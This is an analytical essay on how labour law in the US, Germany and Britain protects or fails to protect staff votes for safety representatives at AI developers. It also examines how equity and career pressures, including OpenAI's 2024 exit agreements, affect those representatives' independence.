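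Tesla had also argued that labour law should not apply to posts on a public site. It relied on a 2022 case in which the publisher of *The Federalist*, an online magazine, had joked that he would send the first employee who tried to unionise back to the salt mine. Another appeals court found that this was no threat, since there was no dispute at the magazine and nobody could take the remark seriously. The dissenters pointed out that Musk was not joking and that Tesla was in the middle of a tense campaign. His account reached more than 22 million people, and Tesla used it to announce company news. Executives at AI developers also make many announcements on the site, and an employee who reads there that she would lose her equity if she unionised is unlikely to care whether the post came from a personal or a company account.

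The other half of the case shows how questioning can lead to a dismissal. Richard Ortiz, a union supporter, shared colleagues' staff-directory photographs in a private Facebook group after they testified for Tesla against a bill the union backed. When an investigator asked where the pictures came from, Ortiz said he did not know, to protect the colleague who had sent them. Tesla fired him for lying. The 2023 panel thought the investigator had been trying to identify a fellow organiser, which Tesla had no right to do. The full court sent the case back to the Board because the Board had not considered evidence that the manager who decided to fire Ortiz was not hostile to unions and belonged to one in Germany. No new Board decision on Ortiz or the post has turned up.

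The case leaves executives with less freedom than the headlines suggested, because the rule in *Gissel* still stands and another court could find the same words unlawful. But it also shows that an employer may face few consequences for a threat. More than six years after the post, no court order against it was in force, and Tesla had been able to take a dispute about a Californian factory to an appeals court in New Orleans.

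An earlier episode from the same campaign is at least as relevant to designing a safety role. In June 2017 the organisers sent Musk a petition about injuries at the plant. He met two of them the next day, a manager invited them to the company's weekly safety meetings, and Musk said that if those did not work out, "we'll give you your union". Employers are not allowed to respond to a union campaign by asking for complaints and promising to fix them. The Board found no violation because the petition had prompted the meeting and the safety committee already existed.

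About a week later, Musk and others discussed by email moving the most vocal organisers into salaried jobs on the safety team. The organisers would then count as management and could no longer campaign for a union. An AI developer could do the same to a researcher it finds difficult by offering her a senior safety post with authority over staff. She might do a lot of good in that post, but she should know that she could no longer campaign for a union.

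### Votes that are not union elections

These rules were developed for union elections, and a vote for a safety council may fall outside some or all of them. Section 8(a)(1) can apply even if the Board does not run the vote, because it protects activities such as organising. If researchers set up their own council to negotiate over on-call hours and protection for whistleblowers, voting for it is part of organising, and a threat to their equity would be as unlawful as it would be before a union election. The stricter *General Shoe* standard would not apply, however, because it covers only elections run by the Board.

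Managers might also want a particular candidate to win. Section 8(c) probably protects a manager who says that one candidate would do a better job, because that is an opinion. But giving that candidate a week off to campaign, or a slot at the all-hands meeting that nobody else gets, could amount to interfering with the council itself, which section 8(a)(2) forbids.

Elections for a panel that only reviews model releases have much weaker legal protection. If the panel's work concerns only the public's safety, voting for its members may not be protected activity at all. An executive could then say "anyone who votes for the red-team candidate can forget about a bigger grant this year", and the Board might have no grounds to act. Employees who had campaigned together for more reasonable testing schedules would have a stronger claim to protection.

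The campaign rules for **a board seat** depend on who votes and in what capacity. When Anthropic's staff vote on directors as shareholders, federal securities rules forbid materially misleading statements to win their votes, and Delaware courts are suspicious of directors who interfere with the vote. Those rules address deceiving investors and rigging meetings, and do little to stop a manager from hinting that a promotion depends on how somebody votes. If staff vote as employees to nominate a director, and the board then appoints their choice, hardly any law governs the campaign, apart from any rules in the company's own documents.

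Employees in California have one further argument, because the state's Labor Code forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activities. The state's courts have read "political" to include causes as well as parties, so the rule might cover the vote if a candidate ran on support for a state AI bill. This is untested, and the rule probably would not cover an ordinary contest over who should read the test results.

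The company therefore has to fill the gap with its own promise. A policy is better than nothing, but employers usually reserve the right to change their policies, and one that management can rewrite during a campaign is unlikely to reassure staff. A signed agreement with the staff group is stronger. Microsoft's 2022 agreement with the Communications Workers of America is a useful model, although it was written for unions. Microsoft promised to stay neutral if employees at Activision Blizzard, the games company it was buying, wanted to organise, and the two sides agreed to send disputes to fast arbitration.

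An agreement for a safety vote could say that, from the day the organisers call it until the result:

- executives may give their views on the role, but not on individual candidates;
- the company will carry out changes to pay, equity and teams that it had already announced, and start no new ones without the election committee's consent;
- nobody in management will ask how people intend to vote, or look for the answer in company systems;
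- meetings about the vote are voluntary, and candidates may speak at them;
- an outside arbitrator will rule on complaints within three working days.

An agreement like this can also cover research leads whom the NLRA excludes. At a frontier developer, a threat about equity may hurt them the most.

### The German and British rules

German law does not have this gap for works councils, because its rule is about the election itself. Section 20 of the Works Constitution Act forbids anyone, including the employer, unions and colleagues, to obstruct a works council election or to influence it by inflicting or threatening disadvantages or by granting or promising advantages. A deliberate breach is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, though prosecutors act only on a complaint from a body such as the works council, the electoral board or a union.

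In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that employers have no general duty to stay neutral, in a case where managers had criticised the sitting council and encouraged rival candidates. But in 2010 the country's highest criminal court held that Siemens had broken Section 20 by secretly financing an employee association that put up candidates against those of IG Metall, the main engineering union. This would be an obvious temptation at an AI developer, which could easily afford to help a friendly list of candidates. Section 20 covers only works council elections, so it would not protect a vote for a separate AI safety panel that the company had set up itself.

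British law lists unfair practices for recognition ballots, the kind that DeepMind's London staff are waiting for. Neither the employer nor the union may pay people to vote a particular way, try to force them to reveal how they will vote, threaten them with dismissal or other harm, or use "undue influence". The law also bans outcome-specific offers, the statute's term for offers of money, or something worth money, that depend on whether the union wins or loses and not on anything that follows from the result. Google could not, for example, promise every researcher in London £5,000 if the union lost, but it could say it would propose a new bonus scheme in negotiations if the union won, because that money would depend on the negotiations.

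These rules apply only to ballots under the statutory recognition procedure. If Google and the unions agreed on a private vote, they would need to write the same prohibitions into their agreement. Unlike the American rule, the British list does not expressly forbid an employer to give an unconditional benefit just before the vote, so the union would have to argue that a birthday holiday, for example, was undue influence.

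### Ten statements by an executive

Suppose the Board will hold an election in three weeks on whether a union should represent the researchers and engineers at a private AI developer in San Francisco. None of them is a supervisor or manager. The verdicts below are predictions under the law as of December 2026, and they assume the chief executive has said nothing else that would change the meaning of these statements.

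| Subject | What the chief executive says | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | "The March tender offer goes ahead as we announced in the summer, however you vote." | Lawful | The company decided before the campaign, and the sale does not depend on the result |
| Share sale | "If the union gets in, I can't see us doing another tender offer." | Unlawful | The company controls its tender offers, and he gives no outside reason |
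| Vesting | "Equity would be on the table in negotiations. You could end up with more, less or the same." | Lawful | It describes bargaining and does not say what he will do |
| Vesting | "Good news: everyone's next shares will vest this Friday instead of in June." | Unlawful | It is a new benefit just before a vote, as in *Exchange Parts*, unless he can prove an unrelated reason for the timing |
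| Promotion | "With a union, you and I couldn't just sort out your promotion between us." | Doubtful | *Siren Retail* asks for objective facts, and the Board may soon drop that requirement |
| Promotion | "The people running this campaign shouldn't expect to make senior staff." | Unlawful | It threatens organisers directly |
| Team closure | "We decided in May to merge two safety teams in January, and the vote won't affect that." | Lawful | It is true, and he has the papers from May to prove it |
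| Team closure | "Our investors hate this. A union could cost the safety team its budget." | Doubtful | It depends on whether he can show what investors said, and on who sets the budget |
| Relocation | "Our London office has no union and plenty of empty desks." | Doubtful | Both facts may be true, but it sounds like the Holyoke president's remark about capacity elsewhere |
| Relocation | "Vote no, and I'll approve the moving allowance you've been asking for." | Unlawful | It promises a benefit in return for a vote |

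The warning about investors would be much safer if the executive read out a letter in which the lead investor says it will withdraw. It would be clearly unlawful if he had made the letter up or asked for it. The remark about London would be hard to defend if he had threatened to close a team the week before. The Board reads a campaign as a whole, so an executive who has made one plain threat can no longer count on his jokes being read innocently.

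If the vote were only for a panel that reviews model releases, the four unlawful statements might all go unpunished under the NLRA. In a German works council election, a similar promise or threat about any of those four benefits would break section 20. Under the British rules, offering the moving allowance and threatening the organisers' careers would both be unfair practices, but the early vesting date might well be allowed.

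## Challenging a vote that was unfairly influenced

A union that loses a Board election after executives threatened employees' equity can file objections to the result, an unfair labor practice charge, or both. Filing both is usually wise, because the two procedures have different deadlines and different people control them.

| | Objection | Unfair labor practice charge |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Five business days after the count | Six months after the conduct |
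| Who can file | A party to the election, usually the union or employer | Anyone |
| Who has to prove it | Whoever objects | The general counsel's lawyers |
| What it can win | A new vote | A posted notice, reinstatement, back pay and sometimes an order to bargain |

An objection normally covers only what happened between the request for an election and the vote, while a charge can also cover earlier threats. If the evidence looks strong enough to matter, a hearing officer takes testimony and makes a recommendation. The regional director then decides whether to order a new vote, and either side can ask the Board's members to review the decision. If the first result stands, the same group of employees must wait 12 months for another Board election.

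A party that objects to a vote has a hard case to make. The NLRB *Hearing Officer's Report on Objections* from the dispute at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, explains that the Board presumes its secret ballots reflect what employees want. The objecting party must raise a reasonable doubt about the fairness of the vote and show that the conduct affected eligible voters, but it does not have to prove that the conduct changed anyone's vote. The Board asks whether the conduct would tend to interfere with a free choice, and weighs nine factors, including how many voters the incidents reached and how close the result was. A threat to one engineer in a group of 900 will therefore rarely overturn a lopsided result, though a threat in a post that all 900 read might.

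Since the general counsel can drop a charge, a union that distrusts her has more control over its objections.

### Two disputes from before the NLRA

In 1930 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the Texas and New Orleans Railroad, which had tried to replace its clerks' union with an association friendlier to the company. While the union was seeking a pay rise, company officers promoted a new Association of Clerical Employees and pressed clerks to join it. A federal judge ordered them to stop in 1927. The company recognised the association anyway, relying on signatures supposedly from a majority of clerks rather than a vote count. The judge held the company in contempt and told it to disband the association and take back union members it had dismissed. He also restored the union as the clerks' representative until they chose otherwise in a secret ballot.

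An AI developer might likewise respond to a critical staff council by producing a petition from employees who want a different one. Signatures that managers helped to collect are very weak evidence of what employees want. The judge's solution of keeping the existing representative in place until staff could vote in secret still seems right.

Steelworkers at Weirton Steel in West Virginia went on strike in the autumn of 1933 to win recognition for their union. They returned to work in October with only a promise from the company's chairman, Ernest Weir, to hold a December election under the National Labor Board, a predecessor of today's National Labor Relations Board. Weir then refused to let the board run the vote. The company held its own election under its representation plan, so workers could choose individual representatives but not the union.

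The government sued, and in February 1935 a federal judge ruled for the company. He held that Congress had no power over labour relations at a steel mill, and he thought the workers were content with the plan. The NLRA became law that July and created a Board whose orders courts could enforce. In 1941, eight years after the strike, that Board ordered Weirton to end the plan. A developer's promise of a fair vote on a safety council would be about as reliable as Weir's promise unless it were part of an enforceable contract with staff.

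### Volkswagen and Amazon

| Vote | For the union | Against | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, Chattanooga, 2014 | 626 | 712 | The union objected, then withdrew |
| Volkswagen, Chattanooga, 2019 | 776 | 833 | The result stood |
| Volkswagen, Chattanooga, 2024 | 2,628 | 985 | The union won recognition |
| Amazon, Bessemer, 2021 | 738 | 1,798 | The regional director ordered a rerun |
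| Amazon, Bessemer, 2022 | 875 | 993 | A judge ordered a third vote, and both sides appealed |

Volkswagen's managers in Chattanooga, Tennessee, did very little to stop the UAW, the car workers' union, in 2014, and even let organisers speak inside the plant. The company wanted a works council like those at its German plants, and because American law bans employer-run bodies, it needed a union to set one up safely.

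The pressure came from politicians. As voting began, Senator Bob Corker said he had been assured that Volkswagen would build a new SUV in Chattanooga if workers rejected the union. State legislators had warned that a union would endanger subsidies for an expansion. The company denied that the vote would affect its decision. The union would have won if 44 of the workers who voted against it had voted for it.

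The union withdrew its objections in April, just before the hearing, complaining that politicians were resisting subpoenas and that the case could take years. It might well have lost anyway, because the Board applies a stricter test when the interference comes from someone other than the employer or the union. In those cases, it normally cancels a vote only if the conduct created a general atmosphere of fear and reprisal.

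Politicians are at least as interested in AI developers as in car plants. A governor could warn that a data centre's tax breaks depend on the vote, or an official could hint that the company might lose a defence contract. Staff should ask the company to agree beforehand to send every voter a written correction of any such claim within a day.

The UAW won easily in 2024, even though six southern governors had jointly warned that unions would put jobs at risk. The union had recently won large pay rises at the three Detroit carmakers, which probably helped it more than any legal complaint would have. But the victory took ten years, and AI researchers who expect AI to begin replacing them in 2027 will not want to wait that long.

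At Bessemer, the employer's own conduct led the hearing officer to recommend a new vote, even though the union had lost by more than two to one. The 2021 vote took place by post because of the pandemic. Amazon got the postal service to install an unmarked mailbox less than 50 feet from the warehouse entrance, beneath the company's security cameras, and then put a tent with a campaign slogan around it. The company also handed out "vote no" items in front of managers, who could see which employees took them. The officer recommended the new vote because Amazon had taken over part of the Board's job of running the election, and voters could reasonably think that the cameras were recording them. The officer did not uphold the union's complaints about extra police and the timing of nearby traffic lights.

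The regional director agreed in November 2021, almost eight months after the count. The rerun was much closer, with a margin of 118 votes. The NLRB's *Amazon.com Services LLC*, the official record of both tallies, also lists 416 challenged ballots from people whose right to vote was in dispute, more than enough to change the result.

In November 2024 a judge found that six violations had occurred before the rerun and ordered a third vote, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Amazon workers in Alabama will have third labor union vote* (2024). The union had also asked for access to Amazon's private meetings with workers and for labour-law training for supervisors. The judge refused these requests because he had found violations by only four of more than a hundred managers.

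The appeal briefs were complete in March 2025, but the NLRB's public docket, *Amazon.com Services, LLC*, still listed no Board decision in August 2026, and none has appeared since. Six years after the union asked for an election, it is still unclear whether Bessemer's staff want a union.

A voting website on an AI developer's own servers would be the modern equivalent of that mailbox. Under the Board's test, staff would have to prove only that voters could reasonably fear someone had read the logs, not that anyone had done so.

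Employers can also object to a vote, as Amazon did in 2022 after a union won at its Staten Island warehouse. Courts do not normally review election results directly, so an employer must first refuse to bargain and wait for the Board to rule against it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026) reported that the Board's ruling against Amazon came exactly four years after the vote. The dispute was still before the Fifth Circuit in October, according to Campbell's *Amazon Union Pans Co.'s Case In 5th Circ. Election Challenge* (2026).

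### Orders to bargain without a new vote

A rerun is a poor remedy if voters still remember the employer's threat. In *Gissel*, the case about the wire weavers in Holyoke, the Supreme Court let the Board order an employer to bargain with a union that had lost the election. The union must normally show that a majority of workers had signed in support of it and that the employer's violations left little chance of a fair second vote. The Court suggested that outrageous violations might justify an order even without proof of a majority, but that minor ones would not justify an order.

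The Board went much further in *Cemex* (2023), a case about concrete truck drivers in Nevada and California who worked for the building materials company Cemex. A majority had signed union cards, but the union lost the 2019 vote by 179 to 166 after the company repeatedly broke the law.

According to Mondaq's *The Cemex Rules May Be Coming To An End*, before *Cemex* an employer could ignore a union's signatures and leave the union to request an election. Under *Cemex*, an employer that receives a demand from a union with majority support has two weeks to recognise it or request an election itself. If the employer then commits a violation serious enough to spoil the vote, the Board will normally order it to bargain instead of holding a rerun.

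This makes a big difference when the violations are modest. Before a vote at a Kentucky distillery, the drinks company Brown-Forman gave staff a $4-an-hour pay rise and free bottles of bourbon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*. The Board ordered the company to bargain. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Brown-Forman had broken the law but threw out the order. It called *Cemex* "an unexpected, unlawful turn", as Mondaq's *NLRB Bargaining Orders* reports, because the Board had made a general rule when it didn't need one to decide the case.

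Two other courts, the Ninth Circuit in April and the D.C. Circuit in June, enforced bargaining orders under *Gissel* without approving or rejecting *Cemex*, according to Mondaq's *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure*. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Cemex's appeal, so the company must bargain more than seven years after the vote. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* notes that the Ninth Circuit also rejected Cemex's argument that the Board had not properly considered the passage of time and staff turnover. A developer whose workforce had grown several times over since the vote could make a stronger version of that argument.

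Judges at the Board still have to apply *Cemex*. In June one of them ordered Amazon to recognise a union at a San Francisco warehouse because the company had neither accepted the signatures of a majority nor requested an election. He wrote that he was "compelled to follow the Board's guidance", according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters claim victory over Amazon at NLRB, next step likely more challenging*. Amazon said it would appeal. The general counsel has since asked the Board to restore the old rule, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis's *Top Five Labor Law Developments For September 2026* (2026). No decision overruling *Cemex* had turned up by December 2026, but *Cemex* may not last long because the Board has three Republican members in place.

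Supporters of *Cemex* argue that an employer that spoiled the first vote should not get another, especially years later. Opponents argue that staff end up with a union most voters rejected in a secret ballot, because of cards that some may have signed because a colleague was standing there. Both arguments are serious. For an AI developer's staff, a bargaining order would also be less useful than it looks, because it legally requires the employer to negotiate but does not show executives that current staff support the representative.

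Organisers should still collect dated signatures from a majority before management starts campaigning. *Gissel* orders usually depend on these signatures too, and that precedent is much safer.

### Can the Board still provide relief?

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It had no quorum for most of 2025, after President Trump dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox. *NLRB Has a Quorum* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, 2026) explains that regional offices still held elections and investigated some charges during this period, but the Board could not issue final decisions. Such delays usually help the employer. The Board regained a quorum on 7 January 2026. In late 2026 it had four members and was deciding cases, according to Legal 500.

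In Wilcox's case, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the President may remove Board members at will. The Supreme Court has since ended protection against such removals at independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). The Board now has four members, so shutting it down would take two dismissals, not one as the post warns. One would have been enough in January 2025.

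These rulings leave employees' rights under the NLRA intact, but they make a remedy less predictable. A President who dislikes a decision against a favoured company can dismiss the members who made it, and a company that expects this has a reason to keep appealing. A second loss of quorum would do less damage to elections than the first might have. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that the Board has ruled that regional directors may keep working without a quorum. A union awaiting a final Board decision would still have to wait until the quorum was restored.

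The removal rulings could also take away one of employers' arguments for halting cases. In *Amazon.com Services LLC v. National Labor Relations Board*, Amazon sued to stop Board proceedings against it, and in March 2026 a judge paused the lawsuit to wait for the decision in *Slaughter* (Gibson, 2026). If the President can remove Board members freely, it is harder to argue that they are unconstitutionally protected from removal. Employers can still make a similar argument about the agency's judges.

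### How a German court annuls an election

German law makes it easier to overturn a works council election. Three or more voters, a union with members in the workplace, or the employer can challenge the result in a labour court within two weeks. They have to show that someone broke an important rule about who could vote, who could stand or how the election ran, and that nobody corrected the breach in time. The court then annuls the election unless the breach could not have changed the result. When the effect of a breach is uncertain, the result therefore tends to be more secure under the American presumption than under the German rule.

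The council normally stays in office until the judgment is final, and its earlier decisions remain valid. Only a gross and obvious breach makes an election void from the start. Voters who challenge an election because the voter list was wrong must generally have objected to the list beforehand, so that they cannot save the complaint until they know they have lost. An employer cannot base a challenge on an error in the list that its own information caused.

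The main weakness is speed. With appeals, a case can take up much of the council's four-year term.

### Writing a remedy into the charter

A vote for a panel that only reviews model releases would probably get none of this help, since the Board hears objections only to elections it runs and a charge may fail as well. The panel's charter therefore has to provide its own remedy, and the company and staff should agree on it before anyone knows who is likely to win. The following terms borrow from both countries, and the deadlines are suggestions:

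- Any candidate, or any five voters, may complain within ten working days of the full count. If someone hid the evidence, the period starts when it comes to light, up to a limit of six months.
- The company and the returning officer must keep all relevant messages, login records and ballots from the day the organisers call the vote, and show them to the arbiter on request.
- The person complaining must prove a breach. If the company committed it, the result falls unless the company shows that the breach could not have changed the outcome.
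- The arbiter must rule within 15 working days and may order a correction, a recount or a new vote.
- A new vote must take place within 30 working days, after the company has withdrawn any threat in writing to every voter.
- The previous representative stays in office until the dispute ends. If there was none, the declared winner serves provisionally, and opinions given in that time remain valid.

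At the slowest, an ordinary complaint under these rules would lead to a new vote in 55 working days, or 11 weeks.

The arbiter should be an experienced labour arbitrator with no shares in the company, its investors or its competitors. The company and the election committee could take turns striking names from an independent list until one is left. They should do this before the campaign and appoint the arbiter for at least two elections, so that management cannot drop an arbiter who has just ruled against it. Voters' identities and choices should stay secret even from the arbiter, unless the arbiter cannot settle a complaint without them.

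The charter also needs a rule for when the company spoils the rerun, or staff could end up like the workers in Bessemer. The election committee could choose an interim representative whom the company must accept for a year. Giving the post to the runner-up would be a mistake, because a tainted vote does not show that staff wanted that person either. If the vote was on whether to have a panel at all, the company could promise in advance that if its own misconduct spoils the ballot twice, it will accept signatures from a majority of staff in place of another vote.

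All of this should be in a signed contract that makes the arbiter's rulings binding and lets both voters and the staff group enforce them. American courts generally enforce such rulings without reconsidering the merits. The contract should also say that the panel keeps its right to review releases during a dispute over the election. Otherwise the company could benefit from an unfairly influenced vote by releasing a model while the post was vacant.

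## How equity and career prospects affect independence

A fairly elected staff representative may still depend on the company for most of her wealth and her next job. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. That was roughly 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. The amounts are larger at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026.

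### How the companies pay

Staff usually receive part of their pay as options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and an RSU is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, mainly length of service. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* explains that many technology companies spread vesting over four years, with the first quarter vesting after one year and the rest in instalments. Under that schedule, someone who leaves after 11 months gets no shares, and someone who leaves later keeps only what has vested. OpenAI cut the one-year wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, which Fortune (2025) attributes to competition for researchers.

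Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (RSUs) vest over four years, but staff could not receive any of the shares until the company went public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

Even vested options can be hard to keep. An employee who leaves normally has to exercise them within a fixed period, often three months, or lose them. In a hypothetical case, she would need $300,000 to buy 100,000 shares at $3 each. If the shares were worth $50 each by then, she might also owe income tax on a $4.7 million gain that she could not turn into cash. Some employers allow several years instead, which removes most of the problem.

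Staff of a private company can seldom sell shares freely, so they rely on tender offers, in which the company decides who may take part. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, sellers needed two years' service and could sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The next sale required only 12 months' service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. That sale closed in April 2026, when shareholders including current and former staff sold about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each.

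OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Sam Altman has ruled out an IPO in 2026, so OpenAI's staff still need such sales to cash out their shares.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November, but staff cannot sell all of theirs at once. Under the lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a company goes public, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most must then use preset trading plans. They commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The lock-up also covers former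 employees, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that the founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year.

At the offer price of $83, Anthropic employees' options and RSUs were worth $232.5 billion, an average of nearly $44 million across 5,300 employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. Most employees probably hold far less. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so at least four in five joined later, when the shares were already more expensive.

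### Three ways equity can influence a representative

A representative who owns shares has an interest in whatever raises their price, which will often be a quick release. If she holds $5 million of shares and expects a month's delay to take 3% off the price, an objection that causes the delay would cost her $150,000. Ordinary trading can cost her much more. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But she and her colleagues would know that her objection had caused the smaller loss.

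Shareholders also lose money if a model causes a disaster, so owning equity does not always give them a reason to favour speed. However, a shareholder who plans to sell soon cares most about the next few months, and she can lose no more than her shares are worth, however much harm the public suffers. A company can grant voting rights without this financial interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders and carry votes on limited matters but no economic rights. These employees usually own ordinary equity too, so they still have a financial interest.

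Unvested equity gives the employer power over an employee, because the company can take it away by ending her job. None of the 1.03 billion RSUs in NDTV Profit's estimate had met their service condition by the day of the flotation, and at $83 each they were worth about $85 billion. Unvested equity also discourages employees from resigning, which weakens the threat to leave that has given researchers their influence. A competitor may compensate a famous researcher for the shares she gives up, but a policy analyst probably can't count on that. A manager can also give a critic a smaller grant the next year, which would be much harder for her to challenge than a dismissal.

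A private company can also restrict share sales by people who have already left, either by excluding them from a tender offer or by letting them sell less than current staff. Anthropic has lost most of this power now that its shares trade publicly, but OpenAI still has it. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been using both vested equity and access to share sales to keep former employees quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

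On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Companies often offer severance pay in return for such a promise, but OpenAI made it a condition of keeping equity that staff had already earned.

The threat depended on several documents. At the time, staff held "profit participation units", claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. Termination letters told leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, and the release contained the lifelong ban on criticism. The rules of the holding company that issued the units let it cut a former employee's holding to zero and gave it wide discretion over who could sell units.

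Some departing OpenAI employees had only seven days to sign their exit papers. The company warned one of them that refusing "could impact your equity". After another refused and consulted a lawyer, the company said it might bar him from selling his units rather than cancel them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, also refused to sign. He expected to lose units worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

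Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the cancellation powers and bore his signature. They made his explanation harder to accept, although he may have signed them without reading every clause. Most leavers had signed the exit agreement, so the fact that OpenAI had never cancelled any units did not show that the threat had no effect.

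Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers. In June, CNBC reported that in some tender offers former staff had been able to sell at most $2 million of units, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said it would treat both groups the same.

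In July the Washington Post published a letter from whistleblowers to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They had already complained to the agency that OpenAI's agreements obstructed reports to the government. They alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive the SEC's whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

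The SEC does not appear to have taken public action against OpenAI over the complaint. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, another private company, $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower rewards, but a fine of that size would have little financial effect on OpenAI.

Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its exit agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In its safety policy later that year, it promised that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising those concerns or disclosing the clause. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic or OpenAI has broken its promises. But SmartAsset advises OpenAI staff to check their own grant agreements because the company's hiring materials do not describe a standard award. Outsiders therefore cannot easily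 tell what every employee has signed.

### Dismissal after 20 months

The 2024 reversal protected only vested equity. The following example is invented, except for the share prices in the last column. A researcher receives a $4 million equity grant that vests over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. The company dismisses her after 20 months, so she keeps 20/48 of the grant and loses the other 28/48.

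| | Price unchanged | Price doubled | Price rose like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps | $1.67 million | $3.33 million | $24.7 million |
| She loses | $2.33 million | $4.67 million | $34.5 million |

The last column uses the $5.61 a share that investors paid in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, and the $83 offer price 20 months later. Few companies have grown that fast, but many staff at AI developers hold grants from that period.

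She would have had to work another 28 months to receive the lost shares, and a new employer would pay her for that time. But a new $4 million grant elsewhere would start at today's price, so it would replace the $2.33 million the lost shares were worth when granted and not their growth since then. A representative whose company has done well therefore has far more to lose than her original offer letter suggests.

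### Careers in a small industry

A representative also needs the goodwill of people who will influence her next job. Managers hand out promotions, interesting projects and computing time. A researcher who spends two years reviewing other people's test results as a representative will also publish less. If her career stalls afterwards, it may be impossible to tell whether the company was punishing her.

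Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who loses her job at one may have to apply to another whose executives know her former boss. Formal references often give little more than dates and a job title, but hiring managers can ask friends about her. The shortage of good researchers helps her, and so does California's ban on most non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in London from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them.

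Dismissal is much more serious for employees on work visas. An engineer on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Her application for permanent residence may also depend on her employer. A representative in that position risks having to leave the country, and her partner may lose the right to work, so a company might find her easier to intimidate than a citizen with twice as much unvested equity.

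Staff may also avoid raising concerns because they have seen colleagues dismissed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* in The Indian Express. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns, but colleagues who believe Wang have a reason to keep quiet even if she is wrong.

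### Does money change what employees report?

No study has measured whether equity changes what staff at AI developers say about safety. Research on other industries suggests that money affects reporting, though the people studied were in quite different situations.

The closest study on equity is by Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), who looked at American companies accused of misreporting their accounts. These companies gave ordinary employees more stock options during the misreporting, and those that gave more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This pattern would be expected if options help to keep employees quiet. But it is a correlation, and companies whose inflated results impressed investors may have granted more options for other reasons.

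Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere, though healthcare differs in other ways too. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. Employees who kept their names secret may have fared better.

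Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide the best causal evidence. They found that employees made more workplace safety complaints when American states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. The states did not raise benefits to encourage complaints, so the comparison is fairly convincing. However, the study did not cover people with $10 million in shares, to whom a few hundred dollars a week may make no difference.

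Wealth could also make some employees speak more freely because they no longer need the job. Others may leave, a possibility Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the flotation. It is too early to know, but vested shares that a representative can sell probably threaten her independence less than unvested ones.

### Safeguards and their costs

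The most valuable protection for a representative is for her equity to keep vesting if the company dismisses her. Executives already get something similar. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, would receive 12 months' salary and additional vesting if dismissed without cause, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

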